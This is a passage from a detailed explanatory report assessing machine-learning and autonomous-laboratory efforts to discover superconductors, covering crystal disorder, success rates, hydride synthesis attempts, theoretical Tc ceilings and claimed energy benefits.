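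Six of the seven compounds that the team expected to superconduct did so. The usual count of four leaves out the two close relatives of HfZrRe4. The exception, Zr2VRe3, formed with the right structure, but its magnetic signal corresponded to superconductivity in only 0.3 per cent of the sample. The team blames magnetic vanadium atoms, which the training data did not properly account for. Zr4VRe7 also contains vanadium and superconducts, but only one in 12 of its atoms is vanadium, compared with one in six in Zr2VRe3.

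The experiments are weak evidence about the other candidates. Of the compounds tested, only Zr3ScRe8 came from the search of all 2.4 million crystals, and the team picked it because it has the same rhenium framework as the compounds that had already worked. Its predicted Tc was above 9 K.

Some of these compounds are also close to known superconductors. HfRe2 and ZrRe2 both superconduct, and HfZrRe4 contains the same elements in the same proportions as an equal mixture of the two. Hafnium and zirconium are chemically similar enough to replace each other readily in a crystal. The team reports that its X-ray patterns closely match the predicted structures, but it reports no comparison with a model in which the two elements are mixed at random. If they are mixed, HfZrRe4 is an alloy of two known superconductors, and its Tc of 5.9 K is unsurprising.

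### Generating crystals with a target Tc

In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) generated new crystal structures instead of searching a list. They belong to the University of Florida group that built BEE-NET and made the two beryllium–hafnium–niobium compounds.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program makes small random changes to a known crystal's unit cell shape, atomic positions and elements until nothing of the original is left. A neural network learns to predict this noise at each step. To create a new crystal, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes the predicted noise until a plausible structure remains.

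Prakash and colleagues first trained such a model on about two million crystals from Alexandria, to teach it what crystals look like in general. They then trained it further on 7,183 metals with a computed Tc, giving it that Tc as an extra input. To aim for a particular Tc, the program predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the target and once without, and combines the two predictions:

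noise removed = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the unfinished crystal, c the target Tc, ε the predicted noise and w a weight the researchers choose. At w = −1 the target has no effect. At w = 2, the value they used, the formula becomes 3ε(z, c) − 2ε(z), which triples the target's effect on the prediction.

A target of 10 K clearly shifted the estimated Tc of the generated crystals upwards. With a target of 110 K, most of the crystals still had a low Tc. The training data contained no examples around 110 K.

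The group generated 200,000 structures, of which 34,027 were distinct and new. It filtered these for metals, stability and vibrations, then ran a full coupling calculation with DFT, which left 773 with a computed Tc above 5 K. The stability filter generously allowed structures up to 200 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull, and only 28 of the 773 were on the hull.

The group then chose which compounds to make mostly on practical grounds. It kept compounds of three elements, dropped those containing radioactive technetium and those that would partly evaporate in an arc furnace, and set aside variants of a well-studied structure called A15. One of these variants was Nb6GaSi, with a predicted Tc of 36 K. Chemists had studied similar alloys in 1982 and found Tc values below about 21 K. The group made 18 of the 46 compounds that remained.

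A ten-minute magnetic test in liquid helium showed that nine of the 18 samples superconduct above 4.2 K. The group then took X-ray patterns of those nine and two of the others, the only two predicted to lie on the hull. None of the 11 had the predicted structure. Later accounts, including the group's own, extend this result to all 18, but the other seven were never X-rayed.

| Sample | Predicted Tc, μ* = 0.10 | Predicted Tc, μ* = 0.21 | Measured Tc | What formed |
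|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nb2TaZr | 19.6 K | 13.7 K | 9.7 K | Disordered alloy |
| Re4TaZr | 18.7 K | 12.9 K | 5.25 K | Re2Zr and a second phase |
| MoNbZr2 | 11.4 K | 5.6 K | 5.7 K | Disordered alloy |
| Mo3NbRu2 | 6.9 K | 1.8 K | 5.1 K | Mo2Ru and a disordered alloy |
| MoNbTa2 | 7.0 K | 2.3 K | None above 4.2 K | Disordered alloy |

Most of the samples were solid solutions, in which atoms of different elements sit at random on the points of a simple lattice. Alloys of this kind are well-known superconductors. Niobium–zirconium, for example, reaches about 11 K, so Nb2TaZr's Tc of 9.7 K is unsurprising. The Re4TaZr sample contained ZrRe2, a compound with a known Tc of 6.4 K. HfZrRe4 resembles the same compound and has a slightly lower Tc.

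For MoNbZr2, the critical temperature predicted with μ* = 0.21 is within 0.2 K of the measured value, but this is a coincidence because the calculation was for a crystal that did not form.

Prakash and colleagues suspect that gaps in the databases made their candidates look stable. For close to two thirds of the relevant element pairs, chemists know of no ordered compound, often because the two elements mix in any proportion. The databases contain only ordered crystals, so the convex hull used to judge stability leaves out the alloy that is actually more stable.

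### Why elements end up sharing sites

Disorder is common in real crystals. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, analysed nearly 220,000 entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the largest collection of measured inorganic structures. They found some form of disorder in 47 per cent. About a third of all entries have compositional disorder, in which two or more elements share a site.

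Two large databases list Hf2MoIr, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, as stable by 12 and 9 millielectronvolts per atom. In the predicted crystal, hafnium sits at the corners of small cubes, while molybdenum and iridium alternate at the centres. For *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues melted the three elements together and kept the sample at 1,000 °C for a week. Hafnium settled partly at the corners, but there was no sign that molybdenum and iridium alternated. Regular alternation would have produced an extra X-ray peak at 23.6 degrees, and none appeared.

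The hull compares energies at absolute zero, but in a hot crystal entropy matters too. There are vastly more random arrangements of atoms than ordered ones, and this favours disorder more and more as the temperature rises. When two elements share a site equally, the entropy of mixing is k ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Half of the sites in Hf2MoIr would be shared, so at 1,000 °C (T = 1,273 K) mixing lowers the free energy per atom by

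½ · kT · ln 2 ≈ ½ × 110 × 0.69 ≈ 38 millielectronvolts

The ordered crystal can be stable at that temperature only if ordering saves more energy than the advantage of mixing, which is three times the larger of the two stability margins. At room temperature, that advantage falls to about 9 millielectronvolts, so the ordered crystal might be stable. But once the material has cooled that far, the atoms move too slowly to rearrange into the ordered pattern. Di Gianluca and colleagues consider this a possible explanation, though the predicted order may instead be unstable at every temperature.

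Either way, a Tc calculated for the ordered crystal doesn't apply to the material in the furnace.

### A test of 34 predictions

Hf2MoIr was one of 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues, also at Florida, made to see how reliable the databases are. All were on or close to the hull in Alexandria, the Materials Project or a third database, OQMD. The group checked which structures formed but did not test for superconductivity. Only three of the compounds came from a list that required a predicted Tc, which had to be above 2 K.

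| What formed | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| A structure on the hull of at least one database | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture of phases without the predicted structure | 11 |
| Something else that the group could not identify | 4 |

The count of six could be slightly too low. In three of the ten disordered cases, X-rays cannot distinguish the ordered from the disordered version. Two of these contain iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost equally because their atoms differ by one electron.

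Only three of the eight ordered compounds were new: GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si. The group also determined the structure of YCoSi3 for the first time, though chemists had reported its composition in 1974. In YAl3Cu2, aluminium and copper mostly took their predicted sites, but the same structure type was already known for these elements in other proportions. The other three compounds were already known, which the group discovered only after searching the literature more thoroughly. One of them, YSnCu, is listed as "theoretical" in the Materials Project even though its measured structure is in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database.

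The databases are also inconsistent with one another. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues describe very different success rates at other groups. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in the right structure, while Narayan and colleagues tried 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. Gautier's group worked within one well-understood chemical family. Its six purest products also lay at least 130 millielectronvolts per atom below the competing phases, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed at Florida. A prediction with a margin that wide can still hold despite an error in DFT and the high temperature of the furnace.

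### The dispute over an autonomous laboratory

The best-known argument about disorder concerns a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab. Its robots mix and heat powders and take X-ray patterns, and software interprets the results and adjusts the recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days. The targets were mainly oxides and phosphates, and finding superconductors was not the project's aim.

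Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They went through 36 compounds that the laboratory had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four faults in 35 of them:

| Fault | Compounds (of 36) |
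|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Very poor fit between the model and the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| X-ray fit made with a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Five of the 24 are oxides of lead, antimony and a third metal. In the predictions, antimony and the third metal occupy separate sites. In the 1980s, chemists had already made versions with the two mixed at random, and the X-ray patterns fit those versions equally well or better.

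Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the data with known ones. If the new material differs from a known one only in its order, the claim needs evidence of that order.

The laboratory's team responded in January 2026 with *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), which explains that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

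This concedes the critics' main point about novelty. The disagreement about what the robots made is now largely about what counts as a success, because the corrected count includes partly disordered versions of a target, as Di Gianluca and colleagues point out. That standard is too loose for a superconductor search, where the predicted Tc depends on the structure, though it may be fair for a robot learning to follow recipes.

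### How the projects score

In the table below, a Tc counts as close if the measured value is within 20 per cent of the prediction made with the usual μ* of 0.10.

| Project and samples | Formed one main phase | Predicted structure | Superconducts | Tc close to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperC, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BEE-NET group, 2 | 2 | At most 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ElementsClaw, 7 | 7 | 7, if similar elements are not mixed | 6 | At least 3 of 7 too high |
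| Guided diffusion, 18 | 6 of 11 tested, all disordered | 0 of 11 tested | 9 | 0 |
| Database test, 34 | 8 ordered, 11 solid solutions | 6 | No test | No test |
| A-Lab, 57 | 36 by its own count | Disputed | No test | No test |

The ElementsClaw row excludes the control, HfZrRe. The predicted critical temperature of Hf21Re25 is assumed to be above 4 K because the compound came from the group that had passed that threshold.

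The projects do best on the test for superconductivity, but it is also the easiest to pass by accident. Niobium, tantalum, zirconium and rhenium form superconducting alloys in many combinations, and half of the guided-diffusion samples superconduct even though the structure was wrong in every one that was checked. None of the projects compared its success rate with that of samples a chemist had picked from the same elements without the models' help, so they don't show how much the models contribute.

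### Filtering out disorder

One remedy is to predict disorder before anyone makes a sample. Jakob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 119,000 measured structures to estimate, from the chemical formula alone, how likely elements are to share a site. It was right for 90 per cent of the structures held back for testing, compared with 65 per cent if every compound were simply called ordered. Similarity between elements is a poor predictor on its own, even though similar elements mix most often. The network did better because it considers the whole formula.

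Di Gianluca and colleagues applied this network to their 34 compounds. None of the 14 with a disorder probability above 50 per cent had formed as an ordered compound. The group then combined three criteria: a disorder probability below 20 per cent, a position below the OQMD hull and no imaginary phonon frequencies. Eight of the 11 compounds that met all three had formed, and none of the other 23 had.

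Valentini, Di Gianluca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion*, state that eight of the 11 compounds "formed in the predicted structure". That is too generous, because only six have an on-hull structure. The other two, YCoSi and YCoSi3, have a different ordered structure. Even these six include GdPt2Ge, which has the structure predicted in Alexandria rather than the one in OQMD, where the group had found it. Only three of the 11 were entirely new and had a predicted structure.

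The group also drew up the criteria after seeing the results, so the criteria probably fit these 34 compounds better than they will fit future ones. ZrPt5Si, one of the three new compounds, is listed with a disorder probability of 0.20, right at the limit. Even if the group had fixed the criteria in advance, eight successes in 11 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 40 and 94 per cent.

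Writing down the criteria first would help, though it wouldn't remove every judgement. In the preprint *Generating is not discovering*, Inácio (2026) registered pass marks in advance for a computer test of proposed superconductors. When a control material passed one run and failed the other, Inácio used the favourable result. The preprint has a single author, at a small company in São Paulo. The work involved no new samples, so it provides no evidence about success rates in the laboratory.

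On 30 November 2026, Valentini and colleagues built the disorder estimate into the generator itself. They gave the Florida diffusion model two targets, a Tc of 10 K and a disorder probability of 1 per cent, and generated 5,000 structures with each kind of guidance.

| Guidance | Median predicted Tc | Predicted to be ordered | Ordered and above 5 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 K | 18% | 2.4% |
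| Tc only | 8.5 K | 10% | 4.9% |
| Order only | 1.0 K | 68% | 7.8% |
| Both | 4.1 K | 57% | 18.1% |

Targeting a high Tc conflicts with targeting an ordered crystal structure. Targeting a high Tc alone nearly halved the share of ordered crystals, because most of the high-Tc examples in the training data are predicted to be disordered. Only 4 per cent of the training data are both ordered and have a Tc above 5 K, and only 21 of those compounds are also on or below the convex hull. Targeting both properties still raised the share of crystals that were ordered and had a Tc above 5 K more than sevenfold.

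The group then compared the method with simple element substitution, which the BEE-NET search had used to produce its 1.22 million new structures. All the structures went through the same filters, which used learned models instead of DFT at every step.

| | Guided | Unguided | Element substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 | 101,595 |
| Stable, with predicted Tc above 5 K | 32 | 20 | 34 |
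| The same, without hydrogen or technetium | 13 | 9 | 30 |
| Suitable for arc melting | 8 | 7 | 15 |

Substitution did at least as well as guided generation, and clearly better when compounds that are awkward to make were excluded. Guidance produced many repeated compositions and halved the share of new candidates close to the convex hull. It also favoured hydrides and technetium compounds, which have a high Tc unusually often in the training data.

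In their 2025 paper, Prakash and colleagues put the success rate of guided diffusion at 135 times that of substitution. They calculated the guided diffusion rate by dividing their 773 candidates by the 34,027 distinct structures. Dividing by all 200,000 generated structures would have reduced the advantage to about 23 times. With equal starting numbers and a stricter stability limit, the advantage has disappeared.

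Avoiding disorder also excludes some good superconductors, such as niobium–titanium, the disordered alloy used for the wire in most hospital MRI scanners. *EP-Flow* (2026) instead presents a model that generates disordered crystals directly, including ones with empty sites. The larger of the model's two main training collections holds about 111,000 measured structures. Using such a model to search for superconductors would still require a reliable way to calculate Tc for disordered crystals.

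For the ordered candidates, the Florida group used the same network to label the training data, steer the generator and filter its output. If the network is wrong about some kinds of compound, it may well have steered the generator towards them. Making the compounds would provide an independent check, but the group has not yet reported synthesising any of the 30 candidates that are suitable for arc melting.

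## Could this approach find thousands of superconductors, or one that works at room temperature?

Aalto's June headline referred to thousands more superconductors, and SuperC hopes to have one that works at room temperature by 2033. These goals are largely separate, because most superconductors have a low Tc and researchers could confirm thousands of them without coming near room temperature. The 2033 goal requires only one material, but nobody has yet seen a superconductor of that kind.

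### Thousands of superconductors

If "thousands of superconductors" means candidates, searches have already found that many. ElementsClaw produced 68,000, and four searches that ended in full coupling calculations each list between 428 and 830. Those four lists probably overlap, because three of the searches started from crystals in the Alexandria database.

Confirming a superconductor takes laboratory work. The number of samples needed for a thousand confirmations is 1,000 divided by the success rate, and the projects so far suggest very different rates:

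| What counts as a success | Evidence for the rate | Rate | Samples for 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample superconducts | 6 of 7 (ElementsClaw) | 86% | 1,200 |
| The sample superconducts | 9 of 18 (guided diffusion) | 50% | 2,000 |
| It also has the predicted structure | 6 of 34, times 70 of 76 | 16% | 6,200 |
| It is also a new compound | 3 of 34, times 70 of 76 | 8% | 12,300 |
| The same, with a cruder prediction of Tc | 3 of 34, times 158 of 543 | 2.6% | 39,000 |

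The 34 are the database compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make. The 76 are known compounds for which Bercx and colleagues had computed a high Tc, and 70 of them superconduct. The 543 come from the ElementsClaw team's literature search, and a network had estimated their Tc without a coupling calculation.

None of these tests used a random sample of candidates. Most groups chose elements that are easy to melt together, and the ElementsClaw team worked with metals that often superconduct, so the 86 per cent is almost certainly too high for a typical candidate. Di Gianluca and colleagues did not pick their 34 compounds as likely superconductors, so their rate could be wrong in either direction. Multiplying two rates also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be, because compounds with a high computed Tc often have poor stability.

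SuperC has reported two confirmed superconductors, both made by hand. The robots of A-Lab tried to make 58 materials in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about a year for 1,200 samples and more than thirty years for 39,000. These estimates leave out the time needed to cool the samples and test them for superconductivity, which A-Lab did not have to do. Several automated laboratories could therefore conceivably confirm a thousand superconductors.

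There are probably enough superconductors in nature for a search to find thousands. Cerqueira and colleagues computed a Tc above 1 K for 2,239 of the 6,912 metals in their training set, or about a third, though they had chosen metals with promising properties. But 70 per cent of those 2,239 have a computed Tc of 5 K or less, and fewer than one in ten exceeds 10 K. In their fit, the number of compounds halves with every additional 2.6 K. The fit underestimates the number with the highest Tc, predicting far less than one compound above 40 K when the set contains two. Still, most of the few thousand new superconductors that a search like this might find would need liquid helium.

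### How far the records are from room temperature

The record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure is still 151 K, which Deng and colleagues at the University of Houston reported for a previously compressed mercury cuprate. The improved form is fragile. It lasts at least about three days if kept at 77 K, according to Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*.

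Experimenters have already reached room-temperature superconductivity under extreme pressure. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe squeezing an alloy of lanthanum and scandium between two diamonds, together with a compound that releases hydrogen when a laser heats it. At about 2.6 million atmospheres, this produced LaSc2H24, whose resistance began to drop at temperatures up to 298 K. *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* (Dumé, 2025) compares such pressures to those at the centre of the Earth.

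The evidence that LaSc2H24 superconducts at room temperature is good but incomplete. Song and colleagues saw zero resistance, and a field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature by 11 K, as expected in a superconductor. The samples were 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for the group to measure the Meissner effect. But the group had predicted a Tc of 296 K for the compound before making it. So phonons can apparently pair electrons at room temperature, and theory can predict it, at least where the coupling is strong. However, LaSc2H24 starts to break down below about 1.9 million atmospheres. In slides for the National Academies, Ching-Wu Chu of the Houston group wrote that hydrides replace the temperature barrier with "an even more formidable pressure barrier".

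| Material | Tc | Pressure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaSc2H24 | up to 298 K | 2.6 million atmospheres | Measured (resistance) |
| Mercury cuprate after pressure release | 151 K | Ordinary | Measured |
| Magnesium diboride, the best conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure | 39 K | Ordinary | Measured |
| LuRu3B2 | 0.95 K | Ordinary | Measured |
| Mg2IrH6 | 65–170 K | Ordinary | Computed |
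| Best candidate of the σ-bond screen | 140 K | Ordinary | Computed |
| Li2AuH6 | 91–116 K | Ordinary | Computed |
| LiMoN2 without defects | 38 K | Ordinary | Computed |
| Best candidate of the 1:3:2 screen | 15 K | Ordinary | Computed |

Even the highest transition temperature computed for a superconductor at ordinary pressure is about 130 K below room temperature, and nobody has managed to make that compound.

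### Is there a ceiling for conventional superconductors?

In the standard formula, Tc is proportional to the average phonon frequency ω_log and rises with the coupling λ. Estimates of a ceiling therefore start with how fast atoms in a crystal can vibrate. Kostya Trachenko of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues derived a limit from fundamental constants. They divided a typical electronic energy, one rydberg, by the square root of the ratio between the proton's mass and the electron's:

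157,900 K / √1836 ≈ 3,680 K

With this frequency, λ = 2 and μ* = 0.10, the formula gives a Tc of about 530 K. Other recent estimates based on fundamental limits also fall between 300 and 600 K. Silicon Semiconductor's *The quest for room temperature superconductors* presented the work as a sign that such a material may be possible. That is fair if "possible" means only that the constants of nature do not rule it out.

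Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, tested these assumptions against coupling calculations for more than 20,000 metals. In the hypothetical compound AgTl2H2, pairs of hydrogen atoms vibrate at a frequency equivalent to 5,400 K, but this motion hardly contributes to λ, and the computed Tc is only about 12 K. The formula uses the average frequency, ω_log, which rarely exceeds 1,800 K. An average of 1,800 K lowers the ceiling to 260 K. That may still be too high, because two of the group's examples from the top of the range, NaNiH3 and BC11, have averages of about 1,100 and 1,200 K in the paper's supplement. An average of 1,200 K would give a ceiling of about 170 K.

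A crystal would also need λ = 2 at that frequency, and the two requirements conflict. If all the coupling came from a single vibration of frequency ω, the integral for λ would reduce to

λ = 2A / ω

where A is the total area under the Eliashberg function. Doubling the frequency halves λ unless A doubles too. And a larger A softens the lattice, which lowers the frequency again and can make the crystal change its structure. In the data of Gao and colleagues, metals with a very high ω_log usually have a small λ, and those with a large λ vibrate slowly. None comes close to having both.

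The best compromises are Li2AgH6 and Li2AuH6, with computed critical temperatures of 109 and 116 K by one advanced method and 83 and 91 K by another. They lie 319 and 172 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull, far outside the usual margin of 50 to 100, and pressures of up to 500,000 atmospheres don't stabilize them much. In general, the highest computed Tc close to the hull is about 40 K, for LiMoN2, and instability increases rapidly at higher values. A hydride is more stable as an insulator, with every electron in a bond or on an ion, so making it a metal takes energy. In boron-doped diamond, the boron strains a very stiff framework, which also raises the energy.

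Gao and colleagues estimate that conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure have a practical limit of 100 to 120 K, and they call room-temperature superconductivity of this kind "extremely unlikely". The paper's senior author, Miguel Marques, is a member of SuperC, and his methods produced the 1:3:2 screen.

Such ceilings have tended to prove too low, because they are based on the metals known at the time. Physicists in the 1960s and 1970s expected a limit of 30 to 40 K, but hydrides have since reached several times that temperature, though only under pressure. The new ceiling is also based on the compounds in a dataset, which is much larger and more varied than the one available in the 1970s but consists mainly of ordered crystals with small unit cells. A few computed values already exceed 120 K, including 170 K for Mg2IrH6, though that value is probably too high because the usual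 μ* underestimates the repulsion in a compound with such a sharp peak in its density of states.

### Attempts to make the hydrides

Mg2IrH6 has attracted the most effort. *Synthesis of Mg2IrH5* (Hansen, 2024) cites several independent predictions that Mg2IrH6 would superconduct at ordinary pressure and lie on the hull or only slightly above it. The experiment instead produced Mg2IrH5, which has one fewer hydrogen atom and is an insulator.

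Two years later, another attempt produced a compound with too much hydrogen. In *High-pressure stabilization of Mg2IrH7*, Sinha, Lu and colleagues (2026) heated Mg2IrH5 with extra hydrogen at about 400,000 atmospheres and got Mg2IrH7, which is also an insulator. As they lowered the pressure at room temperature, it turned back into Mg2IrH5 at about 200,000 atmospheres.

Counting electrons explains why Mg2IrH6 is so elusive. Metal complexes of this type are most stable with 18 outer electrons around the metal atom. In Mg2IrH5, iridium supplies nine, the hydrogen atoms five and the magnesium atoms four, which makes 18. Mg2IrH6 has 19. In Mg2IrH7, one hydrogen atom sits apart from the iridium and holds two electrons, which leaves 18 around the iridium. The nineteenth electron in Mg2IrH6 would make it a metal, and therefore a superconductor, but also makes the compound unstable.

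The rhodium version has been made under pressure. In *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) first made Mg2RhH5, then forced in more hydrogen at pressures of at least 300,000 atmospheres. Their samples superconducted at 18 to 29 K, compared with predictions of 45 to 60 K. Repeated heating raised the Tc of one sample from 18 to 29 K, probably by distributing the hydrogen more evenly, so a perfect sample might have a somewhat higher Tc. The group inferred the hydrogen content from the crystal's volume, and their only evidence of superconductivity came from resistance measurements.

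A compound can pass the usual stability filter and still decompose. Theorists had calculated that Mg2RhH6 lies only about 30 millielectronvolts per atom above the hull at ordinary pressure, well within the margin that screening projects accept. But when Wu and colleagues released the pressure, it lost hydrogen below about 300,000 atmospheres and became an insulator.

Chu's group hopes that its method of releasing pressure will preserve other high-pressure superconductors. It has worked for the mercury cuprate, where the atoms only have to keep a slightly different arrangement. A hydride, however, must retain its hydrogen, which moves easily through a crystal. Gao and colleagues call the idea of bringing such compounds to ordinary pressure "highly speculative", but Sinha and colleagues think it may be possible to make Mg2IrH6 by adding or removing a hydrogen atom faster than the crystal can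 settle.

### Superconductors with another mechanism

The highest critical temperatures measured at ordinary pressure all belong to cuprates, which the screens described so far could not have found. A surrogate model learns to reproduce a calculation that assumes phonons pair the electrons. If that calculation gives a low Tc for a cuprate, even a perfect surrogate will do the same. More training data of the same kind would not help, because the data contain nothing about other pairing mechanisms.

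Cuprates would rarely reach the model anyway. Their parent compounds are magnetic insulators, and most screens discard both magnets and insulators at the start. The parent compounds become superconductors when a chemist adds oxygen or replaces atoms at random positions in the crystal, but the databases list ordered crystals with exact compositions.

One alternative is to learn from measurements without assuming a mechanism. In *Machine learning reveals common features of unconventional superconductors with high transition temperatures*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2026) matched measured superconductors to their crystal structures. After removing near-duplicates, they had 4,253 materials, each described by 147 numbers. Without using Tc, they looked for the directions in which these numbers vary most.

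Cuprates and iron-based superconductors appeared in the same region, although their chemistry and structures differ. In this region, the atoms differ widely in electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts shared electrons), and the average number of valence electrons per atom is moderate. The highest Tc values occur at an average of about seven to eight. The difference in electronegativity also ranked as the most important input to a separate model trained to predict Tc.

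The group then used the region and the Tc model together to rank other materials. This picked out two nickelates that experimenters had recently found to superconduct, and some untested candidates, including Sr2CoO4 and Cs2TaCl6. Physicists had looked for superconductivity in the nickelates partly because they resemble cuprates, so they are a weak test. A bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues removed every material with a Tc of zero from their data, so they showed that good superconductors share certain features, but not how many ordinary oxides and chlorides also have them. Making Sr2CoO4 and similar candidates, including some that the model ranks low, would be a much better test.

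To address the shortage of data, Manium and colleagues compiled a database of published measurements, with 20,354 entries for 6,793 superconductors. It covers eight properties, including critical fields, critical currents and penetration depths. A model trained on it to predict the upper critical field failed for families missing from its training data, as their model for critical temperature had. Its predictions for cuprates improved considerably, though, when it was given the cuprates' measured critical temperatures. Such a model might therefore become useful for a new family after only a few measurements, but someone has to discover the family first.

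### The 2033 goal

Törmä doesn't promise success. According to Aalto University's report in September, she argues that earlier attempts lacked both machine learning and the theory of quantum geometry, and that the potential benefit justifies the risk. In its newer project, the consortium is looking for three-dimensional materials with the right quantum geometry. The Kavli Foundation says that effects at room temperature need a high density of electrons, which flat sheets such as graphene cannot supply.

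Manium and colleagues collected measurements that support that last point. In 382 superconductors, Tc stays below a limit proportional to 1/(penetration depth)², and therefore to the superfluid weight. A material with few mobile electrons has a small superfluid weight and, going by this pattern, a low Tc. The pattern is only an observation, but it applies to both cuprates and ordinary metals.

Others besides SuperC think a coordinated search is worthwhile. *The path to room temperature superconductivity*, a strategy paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, calls for theory and experiment to work in a continuous loop. It discusses six ways to adjust a superconductor, including pressure, nanostructuring and light, but acknowledges that physicists have a limited ability to predict what any of these will do to a given material.

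The strongest reason for doubt is that SuperC's two advantages, machine learning and quantum geometry, don't yet work together. The machine learning mainly finds conventional superconductors, for which a SuperC member has estimated a maximum Tc of 120 K. Quantum geometry might lead to superconductors with a higher Tc, but its calculated effects in the two new compounds are negligible, and nobody has a reliable way to compute Tc for an unconventional superconductor.

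Past progress also suggests that a room-temperature superconductor by 2033 is unlikely. By Chu's list of records, the highest Tc at ordinary pressure rose from 133 K in 1993 to 151 K in 2026, or about half a kelvin a year. Reaching 300 K by 2033 would take more than 20 K a year. Averages are a poor guide, though, because the record moves in jumps. It rose from 23 K in 1973 to 93 K in 1987, thanks to the cuprates. A jump of twice that size within seven years is possible, but nothing SuperC has published so far makes it likely. The consortium's funders seem to know this. One of them told the Kavli Foundation that it prefers projects other funders would consider too risky.

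### Would it save energy in data centres?

Aalto University says information and communication technology could save up to 25 per cent of its energy, but did not show how it arrived at that figure. A saving of that size would be worthwhile, since the sector's emissions will at least double by 2040, according to the university's *Designs for a Cooler Planet*.

Replacing copper with a superconductor would remove the losses in power cables and cut some of the need for cooling. It would do much less inside a chip. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges the wire connected to it, and this turns

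½ × capacitance × voltage²

into heat. The resistance of the wire doesn't appear in that expression. It affects how quickly the wire charges, but a perfect wire would leave the loss in the transistor. A large saving would therefore require computers with superconducting switches in place of transistors. That is a new technology, which would have to be developed and manufactured on a huge scale after someone had found the material.

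The material would also need a Tc well above room temperature. At Tc, a superconductor cannot carry current without resistance or withstand a magnetic field, so it is useful only some way below that temperature. By the formula for the upper critical field given earlier, a superconductor with a Tc of 310 K would withstand only 3 per cent of its maximum field at 300 K, and one with a Tc of 400 K would withstand 28 per cent.

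A new superconductor would also have to be made into wire before it could be used in large magnets. The magnets of the Large Hadron Collider use niobium–titanium, and other large magnets use Nb3Sn. Both materials were already in service in the 1970s. Cuprates with a far higher Tc have been known since 1987 but have not replaced them. Cerqueira and colleagues say that most high-Tc materials are too brittle for the kilometres of wire that a magnet needs. In cuprates, boundaries between crystal grains also obstruct the current, so manufacturers need complicated and expensive methods to make long cables. Niobium–titanium is ductile, which has mattered more than its low Tc.

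Cost also rules out many candidates for large-scale uses such as wiring a data centre, though the few grams in a sensor might be affordable. Cerqueira and colleagues consider even niobium expensive and limited in supply, and ruthenium, rhodium and iridium are far scarcer. Miners obtain these three platinum-group metals mostly as by-products. The 1:3:2 candidates that resemble LaRu3Si2 depend on them, and so do Mg2RhH6 and Mg2IrH6.

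A less ambitious search, for superconductors with a Tc of 20 to 30 K, may be more likely to produce something useful. Cerqueira and colleagues estimate that 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the metals in their set have a Tc in this range. A ductile one made of common elements could replace niobium alloys in magnets and run with simpler cooling. Present screens rank candidates by Tc and stability, but not by ductility, price or critical current. The price of the elements would be easy to add. Critical current would be much harder because it depends on defects and impurities in the finished wire, so engineers would still have to measure it.
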